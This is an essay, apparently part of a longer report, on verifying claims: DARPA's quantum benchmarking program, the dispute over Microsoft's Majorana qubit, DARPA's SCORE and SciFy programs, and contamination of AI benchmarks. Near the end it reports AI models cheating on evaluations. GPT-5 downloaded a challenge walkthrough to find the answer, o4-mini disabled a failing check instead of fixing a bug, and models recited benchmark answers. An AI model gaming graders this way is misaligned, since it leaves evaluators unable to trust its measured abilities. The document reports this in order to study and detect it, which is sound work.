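When QBI began in July 2024, Altepeter said that "our opening position is skepticism", particularly about whether anyone could ever build a fault-tolerant machine with enough logical qubits. He planned to tell each company, "We're pretty sure whatever you're doing is not going to work." He had a reputation inside DARPA for turning down quantum proposals and measured his success by the money he saved. By 2024 he already thought the field might have some merit, but in 2025 he told SIGNAL Media that he was still not confident any company would complete Stage C, though he would be thrilled to be wrong.

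Altepeter handed over the program in March 2026 because DARPA limits how long its managers serve. His deputy, Micah Stoutimore, took charge and announced in DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026) that "it now seems likely" that someone would build a useful machine by 2033. By October, the program officially estimated that at least one company would "more likely than not" succeed.

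A skeptic's change of mind after three years with the companies' private data deserves some weight, but it would deserve more if DARPA had published what changed. The one argument on DARPA's website is that different technologies and companies face different obstacles, so they are unlikely to all fail. By that reasoning, DARPA's forecast can be favorable even if any given company will probably fail. If each of the six Stage C companies has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^6, which passes 50% once p reaches about 11%. If the seven Stage B companies are included, about 5% each is enough.

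The companies also share some obstacles. If no affordable quantum computer can do anything valuable enough, they all miss the target. If there were a 40% chance of that, each of the six would need about a 26% chance of building its machine for the forecast to exceed one half. Some of the companies are also connected. *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft will supply Atom Computing with error-correcting codes and help with algorithms as part of the program.

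### The dispute over Microsoft's qubit

Microsoft's design relies on a type of qubit that many physicists doubt it has made. In theory, a superconducting wire in what physicists call a topological state has a *Majorana zero mode* at each end. The pair stores information jointly, so noise at one end alone should not corrupt it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study from Microsoft Azure Quantum on measuring topological qubits*, George Booth, a physicist at King's College London, said this resilience could pay off in the long term because such qubits would need less error correction.

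Ordinary states in an imperfect wire can look much like Majorana modes. In 2021, Microsoft-funded researchers retracted a *Nature* paper that claimed evidence for the modes and apologized for "insufficient scientific rigour", according to the University of St Andrews' *Critique published by Nature challenges Microsoft's quantum computing claims* (2026).

The current dispute is over another *Nature* paper, from February 2025, which also appeared as *Interferometric Single-Shot Parity Measurement in an InAs-Al Hybrid Device*. It describes a way to read a wire's *parity*, which is whether the wire holds an even or odd number of electrons. A topological qubit would store its 0 or 1 as parity. Microsoft's team connected the wire to quantum dots, tiny islands that trap electrons, to form a loop. They then used radio-frequency signals to measure the capacitance, which jumped at random between two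 values. The pattern varied regularly with the magnetic flux through the loop, as Microsoft's model predicted, and the team interpreted the jumps as changes of parity.

*Nature*'s editors attached a note saying that the results were not evidence for Majorana modes in these devices. *Microsoft's Majorana Qubit* recounts that Microsoft's press release nevertheless announced the first quantum processor with a topological core.

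Both sides agree that the wire needs a superconducting *gap*, a range of energies with no available electron states. Without one, stray low-energy particles would spoil the parity measurement. Microsoft chose where to measure with an automated test that it calls the *topological gap protocol*, based on how current flows through a wire at different voltages and magnetic fields. The paper showed maps of where the devices had passed this test, but not the underlying current measurements.

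Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, analyzed those measurements from Microsoft's public archive. He first published his objections in a March 2025 preprint, *Comment on "Interferometric single-shot parity measurement in InAs–Al hybrid devices"*. A peer-reviewed version, *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport*, appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. Legg found that the regions where Microsoft had measured parity looked disordered and gapless. In one device, changing the setting of the gates at the wire's junctions changed the protocol's result for the same region from a gap to no gap. Microsoft's paper had shown only the result with a gap.

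Legg also found two faults in the analysis code. One step was meant to compare the current at each positive voltage with the current at the matching negative voltage, but it paired them by their position in a list. For one device, the list ran from −66.18 to +63.64 microvolts, so the paired voltages did not match. The plotting code also highlighted only the largest region that passed. After Legg corrected both faults, one device had several passing regions, and Microsoft had measured parity in one of the smaller ones.

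This bears on a reviewer's question, asked before publication, about whether there were other regions "where things didn't work out." Microsoft answered that each device had only one region that passed the protocol within the range explored. If Microsoft's theory is right, parity readout should also work in the other regions that passed. Trying it there could have refuted the theory, and Legg complains that the paper omits this test.

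In a reply that *Nature* published with the critique, Microsoft's team called Legg's argument about the protocol irrelevant. The team wrote that it had used the protocol only to find good settings, that its evidence was in the capacitance, and that a wire without a gap would not have produced a stable signal with two values. The team conceded the error in matching voltages, but said that it shifted the estimated gap by less than 5 microelectronvolts in over 96% of the map's pixels and added one new region in one device. The team also said that the place where it had measured parity still passed the protocol.

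The team had also run controls, in which the signal disappeared when they changed the wire's voltage, lowered the magnetic field, cut the loop or injected stray particles. It reappeared in a repeat experiment and in a second device. This is good evidence against random noise that would appear anywhere, but the controls are less useful for telling a topological state from an ordinary one in the same wire, because an ordinary state might also disappear under those changes. Legg did not directly assess the capacitance signal, and Microsoft fairly objects that he offered no model to explain it.

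Microsoft's defense of its reply to the reviewer is weaker. The team says its statement was accurate because the other passing regions were outside the range where it had measured parity. On that reading, the reviewer learned nothing from the statement about regions where the team had not tried to measure it. Microsoft adds that measuring every such region was beyond the scope of the work, but measuring even one or two more would have helped.

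The company had also relied more on the protocol in April 2025, when its *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)* (2025) cited both the capacitance and the protocol's analysis of the current as showing a gap. In its 2026 reply, the company still calls the two kinds of data very strong evidence in combination. If so, faults in the protocol weaken the case, even if they do not destroy it.

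Outside experts mostly lean toward doubt. Ivezic, who admits he has always distrusted Microsoft's claims, collected opinions on both sides. Steven Simon, an Oxford physicist with no stake in the company, was not certain of Microsoft's interpretation but thought that "it looks pretty good". Anton Akhmerov of Delft called some of Legg's concerns "very much valid" but did not treat them as fatal. Sergey Frolov of the University of Pittsburgh said in Scientific American's *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up* that the paper probably needs to be retracted.

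Even if Microsoft rebutted all of Legg's criticisms, it would not have demonstrated a working qubit. That takes two kinds of measurement, one that reads the qubit's state and one that shows control over combinations of 0 and 1. Microsoft's papers establish at most the first. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *FAQ on Microsoft's topological qubit thing* that, if the company's claim stands, topological qubits are roughly where conventional ones were 20 to 30 years ago. Microsoft, however, said in June 2026 that it expected a scalable quantum computer by 2029. It was announcing a chip called Majorana 2, in which lead replaced aluminum and parity typically lasted about 20 seconds.

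### Whether entry to Stage C is evidence

Microsoft also had an answer that Legg could not check. Chetan Nayak, who leads its quantum hardware work, told Scientific American that DARPA had moved the company into QBI's final phase "after independently evaluating our results", including proprietary ones. DARPA's experts had seen more than Legg had, so their judgment should carry some weight, but how much depends on what they were judging and when.

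DARPA announced Microsoft's admission on February 6, 2025, the month before Legg's preprint on the parity paper, so the decision was not a ruling on Legg's critique. DARPA's experts may have known of similar objections, however, and the agency has kept Microsoft in the program since. The government also had not tested the hardware when it admitted Microsoft. On the day of the announcement, Altepeter said his team was "now" ready to test components and hardware. As late as September 2026, *DARPA is about to get close to Microsoft's biggest quantum gamble yet* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Microsoft would give DARPA on-site access to its latest hardware at a new laboratory in Maryland.

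Ivezic concludes that DARPA judged whether Microsoft's roadmap was credible, not whether Majorana modes exist. But the two questions may not be fully separate. DARPA's experts would hardly have found the roadmap credible if they were sure that the qubit it relies on was impossible, so they must at least have thought that the qubit might work. Judging it worth testing is still much weaker than concluding that it has been demonstrated.

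To know how much admission is worth, one would need to know how often a hopeless design gets in. DARPA could estimate this with the kind of positive control that Kaur recommends for AI tests. It could give its evaluators some designs with known fatal flaws and count how many they caught. Without such a figure, the share of companies admitted still sets a limit. By Bayes' rule,

P(works | admitted) = P(admitted | works) × P(works) / P(admitted).

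The first term on the right cannot exceed 1, so admission can multiply a typical company's chance of success by at most 1/P(admitted). Six of 20-odd organizations, a little under 30%, have reached Stage C, so this limit is about 3.5. If a typical applicant had a 10% chance of success, admission would raise it to at most about 35%, and to that only if DARPA never turned away a workable design. The limit will fall if more companies advance from Stage B.

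So admission is only moderate evidence, but the companies advertise it as more. When IBM (2026) announced its place in Stage C, its research director, Jay Gambetta, said this "validates the strength of IBM's path" to a fault-tolerant machine. According to the same press release, independent experts will now test IBM's hardware to determine whether a company can build one. Stoutimore described Stage C as the point "where we begin moving from plans to proof", which means that a company entering it has no proof yet. Disclaiming any endorsement, as NIST can in its face recognition reports, is harder for DARPA because it attracted companies partly by promising to advocate for those that convinced it.

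Publishing the evaluators' findings would make such advertising easier to check, but the program's rules prevent most of that. DARPA may share the design data a company supplies for verification, and any documents that incorporate it, only within the agency and the QBI team unless the company agrees in writing to a wider release. DARPA reports its conclusions to other parts of the government, but the public mostly learns which companies have contracts. There is good reason for this secrecy, since companies would hardly show their unpublished designs and failures to a tester who might publish them. But it also prevents other scientists from finding any mistakes in DARPA's reviews, as Legg did in Microsoft's code.

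On October 8, 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced about $350 million for quantum computing. *Pentagon Announces $350M Quantum Computing Package* (Ivezic, 2026) breaks this down into $200 million of DARPA funding and a conditional $150 million loan to PsiQuantum. The loan would give the department a financial interest in a company whose claims DARPA, one of its own agencies, is supposed to be trying to refute.

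The department has good reason to want an honest review before it lends, since DARPA's findings may help it avoid a bad loan. Once it has lent the money, a finding that PsiQuantum's design cannot work would hurt the department as well as the company. *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026), an announcement carried by Newsroom America, gives some idea of the pressure. In it, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called dominance in quantum information science "a critical priority" for the president and the department. The announcement also presents DARPA's promotion of four more companies to Stage C as part of an effort to strengthen American leadership.

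Some of QBI's partners have similar interests. Illinois and Maryland both support the program and want to attract quantum companies. IonQ's headquarters and Microsoft's new laboratory are in Maryland.

None of this shows that DARPA has been lenient with any company. Altepeter said at the start that DARPA would spend nothing if no proposal held up, and the payments depend on milestones. In the AD-X2 affair, a National Academy of Sciences committee examined the bureau's tests itself and settled whether they were sound. A similar committee could compare DARPA's reviews with the companies' data, but each company would first have to agree to let it see the confidential designs, unless DARPA made the committee part of the QBI team.

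## DARPA's SCORE and SciFy programs for judging scientific claims

For QBI, DARPA assembled hundreds of experts to examine the plans of about 20 organizations. No agency could afford to do that for every claim, since scientists produce more than 10 million publications a year (Zimmer, 2026). Two other DARPA programs have sought cheaper ways to judge claims in bulk. Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), which began in 2019, studied whether people or algorithms could predict which findings in the social and behavioral sciences would hold up in new data. Scientific Feasibility (SciFy), which opened to bidders in 2024, is studying whether software can judge if a technical claim is feasible.

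A successful replication, a favorable prediction and a high feasibility score mean different things. Replication tests the same question on new data, so it gives new evidence about the finding itself. A favorable prediction is only a forecast, by people or software, that the replication will succeed. A feasibility score measures how well a claim fits what scientists already know, so it can be high for a false announcement or low for a real discovery.

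### SCORE's replications

DARPA wanted tools that would give each finding a confidence score at least as reliable as the best expert methods, according to Social Science Space (2019). The program needed replications to check these scores, so the nonprofit Center for Open Science coordinated them, starting from a sample of 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,500 of these papers were eligible for replication. Teams started work on 198 and finished 164, testing 274 claims. The early steps used random sampling, but later selection depended on which studies teams were able and willing to repeat. Psychology's share of the papers rose from 24% to 35%.

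The teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. In Mayo's terms, these were severe tests of the claim that an effect of that size exists, but less severe tests of the claim that there is some effect, because they could have missed a much smaller one.

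Of the 274 claims, 151 (55%) replicated, meaning the new study found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. When each paper counted equally, the share was 49%. Another 40% of papers showed no significant effect, and about 10% showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was likely, because the program had selected only positive results, which are more likely than other results to be overestimates by chance.

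The replication rate also depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the new data with the original data, which favors the original finding, and the lowest came from checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. They warn against reading too much into any single result. A replication can fail because it missed a real effect or differed from the original study in an important way, and it can succeed by repeating the original's mistakes, such as a faulty measure.

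SCORE also tried to *reproduce* findings, which in its terminology means repeating the same analysis on the same data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers that researchers could test, 74% reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely. Reproducing a result can expose a calculation error, but it cannot show that the effect would appear in other people. SCORE's different measures of credibility were only weakly related, so none is a good substitute for the others.

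### How well people and machines predicted the results

Two teams collected human predictions for 3,000 papers. Replication Markets had people trade assets that paid out according to whether a claim replicated, and treated the price as a forecast. The repliCATS project had groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports that the teams could check their forecasts against only 37 replications. The markets classified 73% of these correctly and the discussion groups 68%.

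Those figures are better than a coin toss, but 37 cases leave a lot of uncertainty. If the markets got 27 of the 37 right, the 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 85%. If the groups got 25 right, it is about 51% to 80%. The Center for Open Science's announcement gave higher success rates, 76% and 78%, but these came from each method's best-performing measure. Before the markets opened, Replication Markets had told potential forecasters in *Help forecast study replication in this social science* that it thought it could beat 80%.

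The algorithms did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems designed to predict what human experts would say about a claim, one of which ran a prediction market populated by bots. The distribution of the systems' scores was modestly similar to that of the human judgments, but the scores failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that did not. This matters for SciFy, which grades its software mainly by agreement with experts, because a system can resemble experts in its scores and still be little use for telling true claims from false ones.

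Later systems did better in a public contest that the Center for Open Science launched in 2025. Each team gave every claim a probability of replicating. The organizers squared the gap between that probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and averaged the results. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. According to the center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, none of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and eight of 15 did in the third.

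The 41 claims in the third round came from a separate project on health behavior, whereas the earlier claims came from SCORE. The teams also knew the earlier results, which may have led them to expect too many successes. The decline suggests that a system tuned on one set of studies may give poor probabilities for another, though 41 claims are too few to be sure.

Such forecasts could help a funder decide which findings to replicate first, but they are a poor reason to reject any one finding. Even in the successful second round, about 33% of the claims the systems rated lowest replicated, compared with 78% of those they rated highest.

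### SciFy and the 2022 factoring claim

Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* introduces SciFy with a claim that Chinese researchers made in late 2022. They said the fairly basic quantum computers of the time could, hypothetically, break the kind of encryption that protects messages and satellite transmissions. If true, this would have been disastrous for the US military, but some experts doubted it.

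The claim was about what such machines could do, so repeating an experiment would not have settled it. A reviewer would have to work out whether the method works in principle, how many qubits it needs for keys of the length people use, and whether errors would ruin the calculation before it finished. Companies in QBI open their laboratories to DARPA, but a rival government is unlikely to do so.

SciFy is meant to automate this kind of review. Its solicitation, DARPA's *Scientific Feasibility (SciFy)* (2024), asks for software that breaks a claim into parts it can check separately. In the suggested design, a planning program uses a language model to propose chains of reasoning and gathers evidence from outside sources. A separate evaluator, which people can inspect, judges those chains. The software may also run simulations. It must also consider whether the parts would work together, since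 a claim can be impractical as a whole even if each part is possible.

One team's system includes a tool that breaks a claim into parts it can verify. Scientific American gives the example of a country that claims to have armor made of a self-repairing material. The armor would have to stay solid in both equatorial jungle and polar tundra. If published research or a simulation shows that the material melts on a hot day, the claim fails, even if its other parts are correct. Another team's system, FARSCAPE, uses several AI agents to gather evidence, rank its importance and reason about the claim, then combines their conclusions. It gives its answers as probabilities and helps people check the reasons for them, according to Georgia Tech (2026), whose research institute built it.

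More evidence does not always help a model judge a claim. In *Experiments or Outcomes?*, Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026) asked language models to judge claims from materials science, with or without details from the papers behind them. With the claim alone, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 67% correctly. When the researchers added descriptions of the experiments but not their results, accuracy fell to 53%, and with only half of the descriptions it fell to 48%. The model did about as well with the results as with no evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was much less easily misled, staying between 65% and 70% throughout. The researchers suggest that models often take an experiment on the right topic as support without checking whether it tests the claim.

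### How SciFy grades the software

SciFy runs for 32 months, with successive tests on materials science, AI and quantum computing. It is cheap by DARPA's standards. Three contracts the agency awarded in December 2024 totaled nearly $12.6 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Three groups seek to automate how to assess enabling technologies* (2024). A single company can receive more than that in QBI's Stage B.

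The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory runs the tests with DARPA. *SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory's benchmark from the first round. Ten specialists wrote 197 new claims about materials, so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each claim has a score from −2 to +2. +2 means the expert is 95% confident that a skilled team with enough resources could achieve the result using current science and technology, and −2 means the expert is 95% confident that it could not.

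One claim is that an alloy of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum superconducts at up to 5.18 kelvin. The benchmark gives this claim a score of −2. Iron, cobalt and nickel are all magnetic at that temperature, and magnetic fluctuations tend to break up the electron pairs that ordinary superconductivity depends on.

Experts also grade the software's explanations. An explanation of why a claim is infeasible needs only one sufficient reason, but an explanation of why a claim is feasible has to cover every aspect the expert considers crucial. This is a practical form of Popper's asymmetry, since one impossible part makes a whole design infeasible.

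The main grade for the scores is a statistic called *weighted kappa*, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. In the version that the benchmark uses,

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If both sets of scores are spread evenly over the five levels, the average squared difference expected by chance is 4. A kappa of 0.4 then means an average squared difference of 2.4, or a typical gap of about one and a half levels. DARPA set targets of 0.4 for the first test, 0.6 for the second and 0.8 for the third, and required the software to outperform the best existing AI methods each time.

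The experts themselves agreed less closely than the final target of 0.8. A second specialist scored each claim, and the agreement between author and reviewer was 0.56. Where one thought a claim feasible and the other did not, the author revised the wording or the score and the reviewer scored it again, which raised the agreement to 0.74. Software could still meet the target in principle. If each expert's score were the right answer plus some independent error, software that was always right would reach about 0.85 against either expert. But that leaves little room for mistakes, and experts may disagree more about quantum computing, the subject of the last test.

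In the first test, teams had 48 hours to run their software on the claims. Scientific American reported in its May 2026 issue that all of them reached "moderate" agreement with the experts, which was DARPA's goal. The article left out the scores and whether the teams had also beaten ordinary AI models. Costello and colleagues tried three OpenAI models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, with a single prompt and no web search. Newer models did better, but all three agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other.

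Clayton Kerce, who works on FARSCAPE, recalled that experts changed their assessments 19% of the time after seeing the AI's analysis. Kerce attributes this to the software connecting more information than a person can keep in mind. That may be true, but a persuasive argument can also sway experts when it is wrong. DARPA could test for this with a positive control, such as showing experts deliberately flawed analyses.

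### Why a real breakthrough might fail

SciFy's definition of feasibility depends on current knowledge and technology, so a discovery that changes either could get a low score. The designers, Costello and colleagues, acknowledge that a new technology or insight can make an infeasible claim feasible, and they want every assessment dated. They also treat feasibility as an opinion, not a fact. Even a well-calibrated expert would misjudge one in 20 of the claims rated −2, and for an agency that wants to avoid technological surprise, that one error could matter more than the 19 correct ratings.

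DARPA asked for methods that would do more than imitate experts and explore possibilities beyond the limits of human thinking. But it measures accuracy by agreement with experts, so software that correctly accepts a breakthrough the experts reject loses points unless its explanation changes their minds.

The benchmark also contains few good tests of this problem. Difficult infeasible claims were much easier to write than difficult feasible ones. A writer could, for example, raise the share of one element until an alloy turned brittle. New feasible claims tended to be either obvious or impossible for experts to agree on without an experiment. A real breakthrough would usually belong to the second group, which a benchmark built on expert agreement tends to leave out.

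*Matter-of-Fact* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) came closer by taking claims from published papers and asking models to judge them using only earlier knowledge. The models did only modestly well, and worse on claims with specific numbers. Strong models that could also use the original paper and later work were nearly always right. Newer models may do better than these 2025 ones, but the gap shows how much easier it is to confirm a discovery after publication than to recognize it beforehand.

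Breaking a claim into parts can make false rejections more likely. Suppose a sound design has ten essential parts and the software wrongly rejects a sound part 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the software rejects at least one part is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Checking whether the parts work together would not correct such an error.

Erica Briscoe, SciFy's manager, told Scientific American that judging feasibility involves "a bit of judgment and a bit of art". She also wants the tools to show how a rival might reach a capability it probably does not have yet. For that purpose, the reason for a low score is more useful than the score. If the only objection to the self-repairing armor is that it melts in the heat, analysts know to watch for a version with a higher melting point.

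## Benchmark scores that did not hold up

A claim about a released AI model is easier to check than a rival government's claim about a weapon, because an outsider can run the test again. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had solved less than 2%. In April 2025, the research institute Epoch AI, which created the test, ran the released version of o3 and got about 10%. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that newer OpenAI models had already overtaken o3 by then. The gap still raised doubts about how far to trust such announcements.

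Bad luck cannot explain a gap of that size. Epoch's test had 290 problems. A model able to solve 25% of them would solve about 72 on average, and would solve 29 or fewer less than once in a million tests. But the two tests also differed, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page on the institute's methods, gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better *scaffold*, the software that lets a model run code and submit answers. It may also have let the model compute for longer or used an earlier set of 180 problems.

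The change of problems probably explains only part of the drop. A model that solved a quarter of the 180 earlier problems solved 45. If the later set included all 180, that model would still have scored 15.5% even if it failed every added problem.

The model had also changed. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a different set of reasoning tests, had tried o3 in December. It said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and ran with less computing power. An OpenAI researcher said the company had optimized the released version for speed and cost. OpenAI had mentioned in December that the 25% score took an aggressive amount of computing, and its chart included a lower score close to the one Epoch later measured. The higher score may therefore have been accurate for a model that no outsider could run.

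### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI had also paid for the test. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 still in preparation. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and did not have it when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for them.

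A developer can have access to problems without training on them, so Epoch AI checked for an advantage by comparing OpenAI's scores on problems with shared and withheld solutions. By 2026, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the main set. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53. The difference is not statistically significant, but the check was weak because so few solutions were withheld. A 95% confidence interval for OpenAI's advantage runs from about −5 to +25 percentage points. On Tier 4, a separate group of 48 even harder problems, the model solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had never seen and 25% of the rest. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs. Five of these were among the 20 that Epoch had withheld, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

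By late 2026, the best models scored far above the disputed 25%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of the model of that name, reports that the model scored 97.6% on a revised Tier 4, solving 40 of the 41 private problems. It also reports a score of 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. OpenAI is the only developer with access to the problems, so access cannot explain Anthropic's score.

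Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the institute addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Both of o3's scores came from the problems as they stood before this revision, so they are not strictly comparable with scores on the revised set. Epoch has since added a test whose answers nobody knew in advance. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove statements written in a form that a computer can check.

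### How testers detect contamination

Most benchmarks are public, so a developer can train on the questions without meaning to. One way to detect this is to write a new test of the same kind and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares scores on GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, with scores on a fresh set called GSM1k. Yi-6B-Chat's score fell from 43.7% to 35.7%, and that of Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 75.2% to 69.0%. Such a drop is evidence that a model was trained on the public questions only if the new ones are no harder.

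Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, show how to separate the two causes. They compared models' scores on original test questions with their scores on reworded versions. One of the tests was HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible ending for a passage. Even clean models, which nobody had trained on the test, did about 21 percentage points worse on the reworded questions, because the rewording had made them harder. The remedy is to subtract this difference:

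contamination gap = (original score − reworded score) − (the same difference for a clean model)

Suppose a model scores 80% on the original questions and 57% on the reworded ones. Harder wording accounts for 21 points of the 23-point gap, and the remaining two are below the five-point threshold that Xiao and Cheng use. If the model had instead scored 40% on the reworded questions, 19 points would remain, which is about the average across four benchmarks for models that researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions.

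Those deliberately contaminated models were positive controls of the kind that Kaur recommends. The method flagged six of the eight trained on the original questions at the default settings, and it flagged neither of the two trained only on legitimate practice material. It missed all eight trained on the reworded questions, but a third set of questions, newly written, exposed the problem.

When Xiao and Cheng applied the method to 47 public models, the rankings on original and reworded questions were nearly identical, and no model moved more than three places. Contamination may therefore undermine a developer's claim to a particular score but not its claim to outrank a competitor. But these models were openly released around 2024, and the leading commercial models of 2026 may differ more from one another in what they have memorized.

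Human scores can also serve as the clean baseline. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American contest for high school students. To allow for a change in difficulty, the paper looked at how human contestants of the same relative standing had scored in each year. The 2024 problems had been online for longer, and many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on them than the human results would predict. QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest.

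The same caution applies when testers compare tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), where AI agents try to rediscover published scientific findings, this comparison gave mixed results for an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini. On easy tasks, the agent scored 64.6 out of 100 for findings from before the cutoff and 42.1 for later ones, which looks like contamination. On medium and hard tasks, it did better on the later findings, and all the margins of error were wide.

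OpenAI's own results for hacking are equally hard to interpret. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. Because older weaknesses may appear in models' training data, OpenAI also built a version using only weaknesses from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the newer version, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memorization may explain part of these drops, but the newer weaknesses may also have been harder to exploit.

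A more direct experiment is to train a model twice, with and without the test material. *Olmo 3* (2025) compared two matched runs of a late training stage in this way. Removing the test material substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks, including the reading test DROP. On a set of LeetCode programming problems, the model scored close to zero either way, so finding a test in the training data does not by itself show that the score is inflated. The experiment also has a flaw, because more than 60,000 training examples related to DROP were removed, and some of them may have legitimately taught the skill being tested.

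### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The clearest sign of contamination is a model that can recite a task along with its answer. OpenAI found that models could do this with tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark it had published in 2024 and most AI developers used. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code before the fix, and its solution must pass tests it is not shown. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were limiting it.

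OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests rejected correct solutions that did not follow some unstated detail, such as naming a new function `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out, as in one task that described a single bug but tested fixes for three.

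The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were the ones most likely to be flawed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, not far above the record.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests checked for a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

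OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 could see the answers, so in the worst cases another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's identification code, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the description of the bug and the exact change that fixed it.

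This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it does not show how many points that added to their scores, and OpenAI gave no estimate. OpenAI also stood to gain from discrediting the test, because Anthropic held the 80.9% record. But OpenAI reported the same fault in its own model and published examples that others can try.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher identified 27.4% as broken, and human engineers identified 34.1%. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 19.7% of the tasks, so by either count it must have passed some broken ones. It could have done so without memorizing the answers, because some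 of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

### Answers found during the test

In December 2025, CAISI published the results of a search through its own past evaluations for models that had cheated, for example by looking up answers during the test. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator set it up, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. A model can therefore cheat without breaking any stated rule. CAISI explains in *Background* that the evaluator's intention is what matters for measurement, whether or not the model understood it.

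CAISI counted two kinds of cheating. In *solution contamination*, the model obtains information that reveals the answer. GPT-5, for example, downloaded a walkthrough of a hacking challenge, searched it for the secret string and submitted that. In *grader gaming*, the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. For example, o4-mini disabled a failing software check instead of fixing the bug.

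CAISI had too many transcripts (records of what a model did during a test) for people to read, so it used AI models as reviewers. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how staff first instructed these reviewers to flag too much, such as every internet search, then examined what was flagged and tightened the instructions. The reviewers were more reliable when given the intended solution to each task, and CAISI combined the judgments of several models to reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes. Staff confirmed every case of successful cheating by hand. The totals are still lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed some cases.

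Scores changed little on most tests. Cheating produced a successful solution in about 0.3% of the transcripts for each of SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. It did so in 4.8% of the transcripts for CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, which requires attacking a specific software weakness.

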